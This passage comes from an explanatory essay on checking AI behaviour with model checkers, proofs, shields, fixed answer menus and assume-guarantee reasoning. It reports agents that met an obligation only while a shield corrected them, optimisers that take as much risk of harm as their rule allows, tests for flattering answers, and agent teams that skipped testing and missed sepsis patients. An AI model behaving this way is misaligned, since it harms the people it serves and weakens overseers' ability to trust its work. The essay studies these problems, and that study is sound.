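where α is the drone, "s-stit" means that it has a strategy that ensures what follows, and ⊗ means that it ought to.

In this logic, an agent ought to ensure something if every strategy that maximises its reward ensures it. If the reward favours flying over the playground, the drone has no obligation, in this sense, to avoid it. Designers can use the check to find out whether their reward leads to the behaviour they want. It finds the best strategy for the reward, removes all other actions, and passes the remaining Markov chain to Storm. On a model of a cart balancing a pole, with 50,000 states and more than 3 million transitions, checking one obligation took 21 to 25 seconds on a laptop processor. The model was an approximation built from recorded runs, so the answers apply to the approximation.

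The drone's reward-maximising strategy scored 142 and almost never avoided the playground. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas then adjusted the strategy, making it safer whenever its probability of avoiding the playground fell below the required level and more rewarding whenever it was above. The adjusted strategy scored almost 120 and avoided the playground with a probability of about 0.75. It would still cross the playground on the remaining trips because the rule allows this and the reward favours it. An optimiser can be expected to take as much risk of harm as its rule allows when doing so increases its reward.

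In another test, agents learned in 24 random grids while a shield blocked every action that would break their obligation. For agents that learned from reward alone, removing the shield cut the average probability of meeting the obligation to below 0.2. These agents had met the obligation throughout training only because the shield corrected them.

### Checking what a model says

It is easy to check whether a statement about a small world with exact rules is true. *Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers Using Model Checking* applies this to language models that explain another system's decisions. An explanation such as "it turned left because going right is a dead end" depends on facts about the environment. The language model answers questions about these facts, such as which action is best, which of two states is safer, and whether the goal can be reached without passing through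 a given state. The model checker Storm computes the exact answers, and a program compares them with the language model's.

The test covered seven environments, including Frozen Lake and a river-crossing puzzle, with up to 20 questions of each type. It favoured questions likely to be hard.

| Source of the answers | Tests passed |
|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 85% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 70% |
| Random choice | 51% |
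| Gemma 3 1B | 43% |

The correct answers are computed exhaustively, but the questions are only a sample. In a world as small as Frozen Lake, a tester could ask about every state. But as the paper acknowledges, even a model with a perfect score might not take the action it names as best when acting for itself, and its explanations might not reflect how it reached its answers.

### Honesty, helpfulness and intent

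Honesty in open conversation can't be checked exhaustively because there are too many possible conversations. It also can't be stated precisely enough, because an honest speaker says what it believes, and there is no agreed definition of a language model's beliefs that a checker could apply. Limiting the conversation to Frozen Lake makes the number of conversations manageable and settles which answers are true, but a checker still couldn't tell whether a false answer was a lie or a mistake.

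Comparing pairs of runs could test part of honesty without defining belief. If a user asks for the best move, the model's answer should not depend on which move the user says they are hoping for. If only one move is best and the two runs give different answers, at least one answer is wrong. This test would catch flattery, but not a model that tells every user the same lie.

Helpfulness is hard to check mainly because it is hard to define. If a user states a goal exactly, such as reaching the frisbee without falling in, an "until" property captures most of what they want. Otherwise somebody has to decide what counts as help, and the smart home shows that this can be hard even with only four options. The Usefulness formula is precise, but it leaves out the 99 extra coins that most people would want the agent to collect. In open-ended work, the number of possible situations also makes checking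 difficult.

Even a complete check of a small world leaves open what a model intends. Çağatan and Zhao found that the language model Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored very well in DeepMind's shutdown environment, but its written reasoning showed that it walked onto the interruption tile because it had mistaken the tile for an object to collect. Checking every state would establish what the model does, but two models with different aims can act identically in all of them. People care about intent because it helps to predict behaviour in situations outside the small world, which a proof about that world does not cover.

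### Does a small version of the problem count?

One objection is that all these checks replace the real concern with a stand-in. A camera light is much simpler than the many clues that might tell a capable system it is being tested, and pressing a button in a grid is a poor model of resisting shutdown. Leike and colleagues acknowledge that each of their hidden scores fits only its own environment and that finding general versions is mostly an open problem. They also say that such tests can reveal a problem but not rule one out.

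The objection is strong when an agent passes but weaker when one fails. For example, the two agents that took the shortcut in 2017 refute the claim that agents trained only on reward behave the same way with or without a supervisor. That claim is about a training method, so it should hold in any environment.

A failure is harder to interpret when the claim is about a particular system. In another DeepMind grid, GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, walked into lava because it had misjudged where the safe gap was. This is evidence that it reads text maps badly, but little evidence of how cautious it would be elsewhere. Questions with exact answers could help distinguish misreading from a lack of caution. If a model can correctly identify which moves lead into the lava in every state and still makes one of them, misreading the map is no longer a good explanation.

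## Can AI systems be built from pieces small enough to check?

No method described so far can check a large language model in open-ended use. But developers may not need to check the model if they can check everything it outputs. The model might write a small controller, write a program that comes with a proof, or pick one answer from an approved list. The checker then has to examine only that output, as long as nothing else the model produces has any effect.

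### Small policies written by a language model

Gross had two large language models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K3.1-Pro, write all the weights of small networks for the taxi, Frozen Lake and the stock trader. The networks needed no training. Each attempt had three steps:

1. The language model reads a formal description of the environment, the requirement and the shape of the network. It replies with the weights, a short explanation, and 5 to 20 sample states with the action it intends in each. A program runs the network on these states and sends back any mismatches.
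2. The language model sees where its network departs from a list of optimal actions, and edits the weights.
3. The model checker Storm computes the probability that the network meets the requirement. If the probability is too low, the language model receives it, along with a sample of the network's decisions and one simulated run, and edits the weights again.

A few ReLU units are enough to turn a rule into weights. Take the delivery robot's original rule at stop D, which was to drive on to E if the door is open and at least two battery levels remain. For a battery level b, the expression

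s = ReLU(b − 1) − ReLU(b − 2)

is 1 if b is 2 or 3, and 0 if b is 0 or 1. If d is 1 when the door is open and 0 when it is shut, then ReLU(s + d − 1) is 1 only when both conditions hold, as in the game networks that Claude wrote. A large weight from this unit to the action "drive to E" makes the network choose it. The step is exact only for whole numbers, because at b = 1.5 it gives 0.5.

These weights reproduce the rule perfectly, so the fault that stranded the robot is in the rule itself. Checking the sample states in step 1 can expose weights that don't match the intended rule, but step 3 is needed to find out that the rule is bad.

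In all 18 initial runs, the network reached the highest probability any policy could achieve, which is 0.82 on Frozen Lake and 1 in the other two environments. Each network did so on the first attempt, before the language model was given any optimal actions or any results from Storm. Storm therefore only confirmed that these networks were already good enough.

Feedback from Storm made a difference in one of six further runs, in which the taxi also had to keep its fuel reserve. The first network met this requirement with probability 1, although it chose an optimal action in only 37.9% of the states. Editing the network to match the list of optimal actions raised that figure to 98.4% but cut the probability of meeting the requirement to 0. After one round of feedback from Storm, the probability was 1 again.

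Even a score of 100% would not have proved that the taxi would meet the requirement, because an action counts as optimal if the taxi can still be sure of meeting the requirement afterwards. A taxi could leave the petrol station, turn round and drive back in for ever. Each move would be optimal by this definition, because the taxi refills every time, but it would never deliver anyone.

Of the language models' 95 answers, 40 had the wrong shape, and in 38 of those a table of weights had 30, 31, 33 or 34 rows instead of 32. Gross suggests that the models miscounted the rows. A simple program catches such errors, and Storm checks the remaining answers. Once a network has passed, its weights stay fixed, so the result doesn't depend on a language model giving the same reply twice.

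The method needs an environment already written as a Markov decision process small enough for Storm. Gross's largest had 16,496 states. The largest networks had about 1,600 weights, and much larger ones would be difficult because the language model writes out each weight as a number. The taxi networks that never completed a third job also showed that the check covers only the stated requirement.

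### Decision trees copied from trained policies

An older way to get a small policy is to train a large one and copy it into a smaller one. In 2018, Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama published VIPER, which copies a trained network into a *decision tree*, a series of yes-or-no questions that ends in an action.

VIPER fits a tree to the network's decisions. It then lets the tree act, looks up what the network would have done in the states the tree reaches, and fits a new tree to all the data. Without this step, the tree would learn only from states that the network visits, and would have no guidance after its first mistake. VIPER gives more weight to states where a wrong action would do more harm.

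A tree is easier to check than a network because all states on the same branch get the same action. The repaired delivery robot needs six branches: two for C (battery full or not), one for A and B, one for D, and two for E (door open or shut). It still needs only six if the battery has 1,000 levels.

Bastani and colleagues used such trees to prove that a player of a simplified version of the video game Pong never loses, and that a controller for balancing a pole on a cart is stable. The trees did as well as the networks they came from.

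The proof covers only the tree, so the developer has to deploy the tree instead of the network. Trees also need inputs that mean something on their own, such as the position and speed of a ball. Testing one pixel of a camera image is rarely useful, so another program has to find the ball first, and the proof doesn't cover that program.

### Networks made of lookup tables

Designers can also keep the network but build it so that a table can replace each unit. For example, a unit whose input is a patch of 3 × 3 pixels, each black or white, has nine inputs with two values each, so a table with 2^9 = 512 rows describes it completely. If the pixels had 256 shades of grey instead, there would be about 5 × 10^21 cases. Listing them at 6 million a second would take about 25 million years.

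*Binarised* networks restrict the weights and the signals between layers to two values, though a unit may still have too many inputs for a table to list every combination. *Truth-table* networks also limit each unit to a few inputs. In *logic-gate* networks, each unit has two inputs, so its table has four rows. There are 16 such tables, and training selects one for each unit.

A table lookup does not depend on rounding or the order of addition. The faults that Szász and colleagues hid in their networks relied on both, so they could not occur here.

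However, a network can need a long table even when each of its units has a short one. If every unit takes its input from a 3 × 3 patch of the layer below, each extra layer widens the area of the image that affects a single output.

| Layers | Pixels that affect one output | Cases | Time at 6 million a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 512 | 0.0001 seconds |
| 2 | 25 | 34 million | 6 seconds |
| 3 | 49 | 5.6 × 10^14 | 3 years |
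| 4 | 81 | 2.4 × 10^24 | 13 billion years |

For deeper networks, a verifier can combine the tables into one logical formula and give it to a *SAT solver*, a program that searches for values that make a formula true. The formula describes an input that violates the property, so if the solver shows that no values make it true, the property holds for every input. Deciding whether such values exist is NP-complete too, but solvers can often rule out huge numbers of cases at once.

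Kresse, Yu and colleagues did this for logic-gate networks in *Logic Gate Neural Networks are Good for Verification* (2025). One of the properties they checked was fairness, meaning that changing a protected attribute, such as a person's sex, never changes the decision. This is a hyperproperty, like the requirement that the robot behave the same whether the camera light is on or off. The check covers all inputs, not just those near a few examples.

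Binary weights alone do not make a network easy to verify, as the traffic sign classifiers in the 2026 competition showed.

These designs are also less accurate than ordinary networks on harder tasks. In 2024, Petersen, Kuehne and colleagues reached 86.29% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, with a network of 61 million logic gates. Ordinary networks get more than 95%. Even if a solver can search a network completely, someone has to specify the property to check, and nobody has a formula for which arrangements of pixels show a stop sign.

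### Software that comes with a proof

A language model can also write an ordinary program together with a proof about it. Until recently, such proofs took too much work for most software. According to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025), the proof for seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years and ran to 200,000 lines, for 8,700 lines of code.

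Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The project started from existing fuzz tests, which feed a library generated inputs and report any crash. It replaced this sampling with a statement about every input up to a certain size.

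EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) states that for any input under 64 MB, the compiled test program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion. The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits, so they cannot be tested one by one.

A proof can cover them with the kind of argument that worked for the robot with the 1,000-level battery. Suppose a loop reads a file one byte at a time and must not read past the end. Its position starts within the file, and if the loop always stops at the last byte, each pass leaves the position within the file, whether the file has ten bytes or 60 million.

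The proofs run to 180 million lines (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026), and nobody is going to read them all. *Prediction* (Kleppmann, 2025) explains that nobody has to, because a small program called a proof checker examines every step and rejects any proof that contains a mistake. It doesn't matter if the language model makes things up, because it then has to try again. In this project the checker was the kernel of Rocq, a long-established proof system.

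*Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site OpenNET, reports that the proof for a program with 18,000 machine instructions was about 600,000 lines long, or 33 lines per instruction. It also says Claude found hundreds of bugs that fuzz tests had missed, including a buffer overflow (writing past the end of allotted memory) in the widely used library libexpat.

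The whole project took a few weeks, which is not directly comparable with seL4's 20 person-years because the seL4 proof shows that the program does what its specification describes. These 239 proofs show only that test programs don't crash, so a decompression library that always returned an empty file would pass.

### What the software proofs leave open

The proofs describe a simplified computer with a RISC-V processor, a fixed amount of memory, a model of the Linux operating system and only one thread of execution. Most servers and laptops use other processors. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) announces a proof that covers a whole Linux process on x86, the most common processor type in PCs. Both projects work on compiled code, so their proofs don't depend on the compiler being correct.

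The proofs also cover only the parts of each library that the tests run. Where Claude had to fix a bug first, the proof applies to the repaired version, and users of the old version still have the bug.

Faults can also occur in the software that a verified program runs on. In a separate project, ten AI agents wrote a version of the compression library zlib in Lean, another proof system, and proved it correct. kirancodes.me's *who watches the watchers* reports that fuzz tests then found a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every Lean program needs. The zlib proof was still valid, but the runtime's correctness was one of its assumptions.

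As proofs become easier to produce, choosing what to prove matters more. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that the bottleneck is now writing specifications and choosing the right models and assumptions. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is optimistic about the field but gains little confidence from hearing a system called "formally verified", because people use the phrase to mean very different things.

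A published standard can help. OpenNET reports that Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib follows RFC 1950, which defines the format and was written long before the proof, for other purposes. New software often has no such standard, and if one model writes the program, the specification and the proof, it can repeat the same misunderstanding in all three. The rook network and its solver had this problem, since they shared a wrong rule about captures.

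All these proofs are about programs, not the model that wrote them. They bear on AI behaviour when the program controls the system. For example, a developer could ask a language model to write the delivery robot's control code and prove that the battery never runs out away from the charger, then install only the code. The robot would then have a guarantee that no language model controlling it directly could match, but it couldn't handle situations the code wasn't written for.

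### Choosing from a fixed menu

Some tasks, such as recognising a skin condition from a photograph, need judgement that nobody can write down as a short program. A developer can leave the judgement to an unverified model but restrict its answers to a list.

Bruce (2026) reports in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* that Utah has allowed an AI from Nolla Health to prescribe acne treatments to new patients. The system receives photographs of the patient's face and a set of clinical data, and it can choose only from treatment plans approved in advance (ASCO AI in Oncology, *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions*, 2026).

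"Every prescription is on the approved list" therefore holds for every possible photograph, and we can establish this without analysing the model. But the property would also hold if the system picked a treatment at random, so it doesn't show that the treatment is correct. The agents on Frozen Lake were also limited to a fixed list, of four moves, and most of the agents fell into the water.

The menu is useful because it limits how bad a wrong choice can be. The pilot accepts only adults whose acne is not severe, and it offers only treatments applied to the skin. This excludes isotretinoin, an oral acne drug that can cause severe birth defects. Doctors can check each item in advance, and if all of them are tolerable for every eligible patient, a mistake mostly wastes time and money. A shorter menu gives no such protection if a wrong choice could be disastrous, as when the only options are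 to open a dam or keep it shut.

A developer could extend the check to facts about the patient. Ten treatments and eight yes-or-no questions, about pregnancy, allergies and so on, would make 10 × 2^8 = 2,560 combinations. That is few enough for doctors to mark the unsafe ones and for software to block them, much as a shield blocks unsafe actions.

No such table can cover the photographs. Rosacea, for example, can look like acne but needs different treatment. A patient with rosacea could answer every question correctly and still get the wrong treatment, even if it was approved and had no known risk for them. The table also relies on the patient's answers, just as the proof about the emergency landing relied on the aircraft's beliefs.

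The evidence that the system chooses well comes from samples. Nolla Health reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its recommendations in real cases. A disagreement is not always an error, since two doctors may also disagree. For the first 100 patients in the pilot, a physician approves each prescription before the patient receives it. For the next 500, the system prescribes on its own and a physician reviews its decisions daily. After that, physicians review a sample every week.

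If clinicians disagree with 4% of the prescriptions, about 20 of those 500 patients will receive a prescription the reviewer would not have chosen, and the reviewer will find out only afterwards. Serious harm should be much rarer, but the pilot can't show how rare. Even if none of the first 600 patients is seriously harmed, the 3/n bound still allows a rate of one in 200.

Utah's legal arrangements reflect this gap. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) and Nolla Health allows the company to offer only the services in its approved proposal, and bars it from excluding liability in its terms of service for harm that the system's outputs cause. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) reports that the state has since drafted a law defining meaningful review as a licensed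 provider judging "the specific output for the specific individual" before it reaches the patient. Neither approving a list of treatments nor the daily and weekly reviews in the pilot's later stages would meet that definition.

Developers can now restrict a model to a fixed set of answers in almost any application. OpenAI's *Build more responsive apps with the Decisions API* (2026) announces a service for this. The developer writes the question and lists the allowed answers, and the model picks one, gives a score on a fixed scale, or estimates the probability that a statement is true.

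*OpenAI Makes Decisions API Generally Available With GPT-6 Luna* (2026) reports that the software company Box uses the service to sort business documents and sends low-confidence cases to human reviewers. This helps only if the model's confidence is low when it is wrong, and the menu cannot guarantee that either. Box's published test of how well the service chooses the next step for a document had 30 cases.

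One request to the service can contain up to 400 questions. If each has two allowed answers, a developer can read all 800 answers, but there are about 10^120 ways to combine them.

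## Do checked pieces add up to a checked system?

The number of combinations also grows quickly when checked parts work together. *Assume-guarantee reasoning* is meant to avoid going through them all by checking each part separately, under an assumption about how the other parts behave.

### Two parts, two checks

Suppose a delivery robot and the controller of an automatic door have 10,000 states each. Property P is that the door never closes on the robot. Before entering the doorway, the robot switches on a signal and confirms that the door is open, and it keeps the signal on until it is through. Assumption A is that an open door stays open while the signal is on.

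The proof has two halves:

1. If A holds, the robot meets P. The checker goes through the robot's states and confirms that the signal is on whenever the robot is in the doorway.
2. The door controller always ensures A. The checker goes through the controller's states, tries each with the signal on and off, and confirms that an open door never starts to close while the signal is on.

*Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) gives the rule in this form: from ⟨A, M₁, P⟩ and ⟨true, M₂, A⟩, conclude ⟨true, M₁ ‖ M₂, P⟩. The first triple means that any system that contains part M₁ and meets A also meets P. "True" means that no assumption is needed, and M₁ ‖ M₂ is the two parts running together.

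Each check must cover both values that the other part can send, so the two checks cover at most 40,000 cases. The joint system has up to 10^8 states. A computer doing 6 million checks a second could check them all in 17 seconds, so checking two parts separately saves little time. But ten such parts have up to 10^40 joint states, while ten separate checks need only a few hundred thousand cases, if simple assumptions are enough to connect them.

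### Where the argument breaks

The most common failure happens when a proof relies on an assumption that nobody guarantees. The robot's supplier proves P assuming that an open door stays open during the signal. The door's supplier proves that every door shuts within ten seconds of a fire alarm. Both proofs are correct, but the door can still close on the robot during a fire.

Assumptions can also be circular. Suppose two robots meet at a narrow doorway, and each has a proof that it will go through eventually if the other goes first. Both proofs are correct even if neither robot goes first and both wait for ever.

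Circular assumptions are sometimes sound. If each part meets its specification at every step as long as the other has met its own at all earlier steps, neither can be the first to fail. Neither part therefore ever fails. This argument works for "never" properties, because any violation happens at a particular step. It doesn't cover "eventually" properties, because a system can violate one by waiting forever, without a particular step at which the violation happens.

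Finally, parts can affect each other through a channel that no model includes. Suppose the door and the robots' charger share a power supply. When one robot starts charging, the voltage dips, the door controller restarts, and it loses the signal from a second robot in the doorway. A search of all the joint states would miss this too, because neither model includes the power supply.

### When every part is safe and the whole is not

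Some properties can fail for the whole system even if every part has them and no assumption was forgotten. Secrecy is the classic example. Suppose two boxes handle private bits and publish one bit each. The notation x ⊕ y means 1 if the bits x and y differ and 0 if they are the same.

- Box 1 receives a secret bit s and a private input u. It flips a coin a, sends a out on a private wire, and publishes s ⊕ u ⊕ a.
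- Box 2 receives a private input v. It flips a coin b, sends b out on a private wire, and publishes v ⊕ b.

Because the public never sees the coins, each box's published bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever its private inputs are, so neither box reveals any private information. Connecting each box's private output to the other's private input then makes u = b and v = a.

| Coins a and b | Box 2 publishes | Box 1 publishes if s = 0 | Box 1 publishes if s = 1 |
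|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The published bits match if s is 0 and differ if s is 1, so anyone who compares them learns the secret without seeing a private wire.

Connecting parts removes runs, because the two ends of a wire must now carry the same value. Removing runs cannot break a property that says something never happens, but it can break secrecy. Secrecy requires that whatever the public sees could have come from a run where the secret s is 0 or from one where it is 1, and the connection can remove one of those runs.

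Daryl McCullough, a computer security researcher, raised the problem in *Specifications for Multi-Level Security and a Hook-Up Property* (1987) and *Noninterference and the composability of security properties* (1988). His solution was a stricter property called *restrictiveness*. In *A hookup theorem for multilevel security* (1990), he reports that restrictive systems remain restrictive when connected. The two boxes leak when connected, so at least one of them must lack this property. Box 1 is easily shown to lack it, because if someone feeds its coin back into its own input, it publishes s ⊕ a ⊕ a, which is s.

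Removing the wire from Box 2 back to Box 1 breaks the loop, so the coin b stays hidden and the leak disappears. In *The composability of non-interference*, Zakinthinos and Lee (1995) proved that connecting systems without feedback always preserves noninterference, and gave a way to preserve it when there is feedback.

John McLean's *A general theory of composition for a class of "possibilistic" properties* covers a family of such properties. They generally hold when systems run side by side or in a chain, but can fail under feedback or when a programmer fills in a detail that the design left open. For example, if the programmer implements Box 1's coin as a constant 0, the box publishes s ⊕ u, which reveals s to anyone who knows u.

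The requirement that a robot drive the same way whether or not a camera is recording belongs to this family. If the parts make no random choices and each passes its own check, the connected system also meets the requirement, as long as nothing the camera light can affect feeds into an input that the separate checks assumed the light could not affect. Language-model agents usually choose their words at random, so checking two of them separately would not establish what they reveal together.

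### Replacing a camera with an assumption

Perception is the hardest part to fit into this scheme. Boeing has an experimental system that keeps an aircraft on the centre line of a taxiway. Its 24-layer neural network, TaxiNet, takes a colour image of 360 × 200 pixels and estimates the aircraft's heading and distance from the centre line. The number of possible images has about 520,000 digits.

Păsăreanu and colleagues left out the camera and the network, and let the estimates take any value. They then computed which sequences of estimates would keep the aircraft within 8 metres of the line and 35 degrees of straight ahead. The result is the *weakest assumption*, which rules out as few networks as possible. With three bands for position and three for heading, the controller and aircraft have 99 states and the assumption has 7. With 101 position bands, the controller and aircraft have 92,709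 states and the assumption has 301, which took 82 seconds to compute.

The network can satisfy the assumption even when its estimate is wrong. When the aircraft is right of the line and pointing further right, three of the nine possible estimates in the coarse model are safe, because all three make the controller steer left. One of them is the wrong estimate "on the line, pointing right".

The second half of the rule requires a proof that the camera and network always satisfy the assumption, which Păsăreanu and colleagues consider infeasible. They instead propose a monitor that follows the estimates during taxiing and aborts if they leave the permitted sequences. Because the monitor has no access to the aircraft's true position, it has to use a stricter assumption that mentions only the estimates. The guarantee then holds whatever images the camera produces. However, the probability of an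 abort tends towards 1 as the run gets longer, though more slowly with a more accurate network.

The guarantee still depends on the model of how the aircraft moves. In that model, an aircraft that starts on the line, pointing straight ahead, stays there until somebody steers. A network that always output "on the line, pointing straight" would therefore pass the monitor even if its camera were covered. On a real taxiway, a crosswind or a bend could then take the aircraft off the tarmac without triggering an alarm. Aborting also has to be safe, which is easier to arrange on a taxiway than in the air.

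### Replacing a camera with its error rates

An alternative is to measure how often the network is wrong. In *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) ran TaxiNet on 11,108 images and recorded its estimates for each true position and heading. The table gives the results for heading.

| True heading | Images | Read as straight | Read as left | Read as right |
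|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 7,035 | 67.5% | 30.4% | 2.1% |
| Left | 2,101 | 4.3% | 95.7% | 0% |
| Right | 1,972 | 37.7% | 10.7% | 51.6% |

These percentages replace the camera and network in a Markov chain of the whole system. PRISM, a probabilistic model checker, then computes the probability that the aircraft leaves the taxiway or turns too far. The size of the network does not affect this calculation. A filter that discards images the network is likely to get wrong let through 82% of all images and raised heading accuracy from 70% to 76%, which made the system safer.

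As with the chains estimated from agents' logs, the percentages come from a sample. The study assumes that the images are independent draws from a distribution that never changes. In practice, a shadow that causes an error in one image is likely to be in the next one too. If the aircraft stays turned to the right for five images, the chain gives a 2.7% probability (0.484^5) that the network misreads all five. If the cause of the first error persists, the probability could be close to 48%.

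The distribution matters a lot, as the effect of lighting shows. Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, found that TaxiNet estimated the heading correctly in 91% of bright images and 54% of dark ones. They modelled 40 steps of taxiing, with the aircraft at least 90% likely to start on the line and pointing straight. The worst-case probability of straying too far was 0.030 in bright conditions and 0.551 in dark ones. A single model built from all the images gave 0.307, which far overstates the risk in bright conditions and far understates it in dark ones.

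Splitting the run by lighting brings back the assume-guarantee rule, this time between one stretch of taxiing and the next. Let φ be a condition on where the aircraft is likely to be. If every stretch that starts with φ also ends with φ (given that nothing has gone wrong), and fails with probability at most ε, then k stretches in any order fail with probability at most

1 − (1 − ε)^k.

With ε = 1%, the probability of failure over ten stretches is at most 9.6%, whatever order light and dark come in. This bound holds only if someone has measured the network in every condition that occurs, so including rain would require images taken in rain.

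*Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (Peper, Miao and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to keep a weaker guarantee when the system moves to a new environment. The method builds a model that gives a range for each error probability, and computes the lowest chance of a safe run within those ranges. It then uses data from the new environment to estimate how likely the true error probabilities there are to lie within the ranges. The result combines both numbers, for example 90% confidence that at least 95% of runs are safe. The method distinguished familiar conditions from changed ones in two simulated tasks, but it needs new runs in each new environment.

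### Replacing a camera with generated images

A third approach keeps the perception network and replaces only the camera, using a second network that generates an image for each state. A verifier can then analyse the whole loop. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, did this for a car that must brake for an obstacle. They divided distances up to 60 metres and speeds up to 30 metres per second into 10,000 cells. With 32 × 32-pixel greyscale images, they proved 6,536 cells safe and found a crash in each of the other 3,464. The best earlier method had left 38% of the cells undecided.

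No controller could avoid many of those crashes. The brakes in the model are too weak to stop in time from about 32% of the state space, and the cells with crashes make up 35% of it.

The proof took 1,043 hours on a graphics processor and covers every image the generator can produce. But those images match the simulator's poorly, scoring 0.449 on a standard measure of structural similarity where 1 means identical. Akinwande and colleagues trained a better generator for colour images, which scores 0.823 and takes physical conditions as inputs, so that a range of inputs corresponds to a range of conditions. With it, they have decided over 80% of the cells so far, using a simpler perception network than the original benchmark's.

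They acknowledge that no formal guarantee connects either generator to a real camera. All the images came from a simulator, so even a generator that reproduced them perfectly would leave the step from simulator to road untested.

### Steps too small to go wrong

In AI alignment, the proposal closest to assume-guarantee reasoning is Paul Christiano's *iterated amplification*. A human overseer answers a hard question by splitting it into easier ones and giving those to AI assistants. Developers then train a new assistant to imitate the overseer and the old assistants working together, and repeat the process with the new one. In the ideal version, each person in a huge tree of people receives a question, may pass on subquestions, and returns an answer.

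William Saunders's 2018 post *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* distinguishes two kinds of oversight. In *high-bandwidth oversight*, the overseer sees a large input, such as a whole document, while in *low-bandwidth oversight* each overseer sees only a tiny piece of the problem.

The argument for tiny pieces is that people, and systems trained to imitate them, can go wrong on unusual inputs. A long text might persuade its reader to do something harmful, and nobody can test all long texts. But if each step receives at most two words from a vocabulary of 1,000, there are only about a million possible inputs. A person who spent ten seconds on each, eight hours a day, could check them all in about a year. With three words, it would take more than 300 years, even working around the clock.

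The restriction makes the system much less capable. Someone translating a sentence normally reads all of it and relies on a feel for the language, which is of little use if nobody may see more than two words. The designers have to break translation into explicit rules for grammar, meaning and tone, and into notes that workers pass to one another. For tasks that people can do but cannot explain, such rules may not exist. Even researchers who like the general approach have doubted that a low-bandwidth system could compete with others.

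It is also unclear how much safer the restriction makes a system. In an extreme case, a worker receives two bits and answers 0 if both are 1, and 1 otherwise. Anyone can check all four possible inputs in a few seconds. But engineers can build every digital circuit from this one operation, including a computer that runs a program for planning a fraud. Every step would pass its check, because the harm comes from how the steps are connected.

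A related worry is that, on problems people solve with a flash of insight, a low-bandwidth system might have to try a huge number of candidate answers and keep the one that scores best. That answer may score well because it exploits a flaw in the scoring. Small steps would help here only if the designers could also build the scoring from them and make it hard to fool.

Checking the steps does settle some questions about the whole. If no worker can send an email and there is no other way to send one, the system never sends an email, however the steps are combined. This works for harmful acts that a single step has to carry out, but a misleading plan or a false answer may involve no such step.

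### Teams of well-behaved agents

Experiments with teams of language-model agents address a looser version of the same question. Nobody has checked these agents exhaustively, but their developers have trained each one to behave well alone. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same Claude model. The manager split each task into eight modules, one for each programmer.

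One task was to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treatment costs $4,000, discharge costs $500, and a missed case is fatal. The agents were told to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient at or below $1,000. No program could do both, because catching 27 of the 28 cases among the 100 test patients costs at least $1,445 per patient, so the agents had to choose which target to miss.

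With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's programs than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and 5 points or less for the other two. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, the gap was smallest for Mythos Preview, at 3 points, and 12 to 17 points for the others. The results for a single agent, or for a team on another task, were therefore a poor guide to how a team would do.

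Srinivasan and colleagues looked for the cause in the agents' transcripts. Agents in teams were less likely to test the complete program on real data and less likely to notice that it was missing patients. When they did notice, they were less likely to fix the problem, which often lay outside their own module. The sepsis gap averaged 24 points across the five models. It fell to 4 points after the analysis accounted for whether anyone had tested the program, noticed harm and tried to fix it.

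Here the agents make the assumption that nobody guarantees, since each works on its own module and leaves the safety of the whole to someone else. But the evidence is limited. A language model labelled the transcripts after being told how each run turned out, which may have influenced its labels, although it had to quote evidence for them. On the news task, the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model.

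Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems, and neither did a group chat. In the most reliable remedy, the manager wrote a safety specification for the whole program, and one programmer was responsible for meeting it and could change any module. On the sepsis task, this brought every model's team back to about the level of a single agent.

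### Agents with different users

The agents in those teams shared a goal. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) uses 77 scenarios to study agents that each serve a different person and compete for a limited resource. It compares these teams with a single coordinator that serves everyone. The table shows how close the teams and the coordinator came to the best possible result in three of the four settings. For the fourth, the clinic, it gives the share of urgent patients who got an appointment in time without another patient losing theirs for good.

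| Setting | Model | Coordinator | Team that can exchange messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers sharing a computing budget | Opus 5 | 64% | 30% |
| | Sonnet 5 | 32% | 12% |
| Programmers sharing a release deadline | Opus 5 | 92% | 81% |
| | Sonnet 5 | 93% | 78% |
| Patients sharing a clinic's calendar | Opus 5 | 84% | 71% |
| | Sonnet 5 | 74% | 65% |

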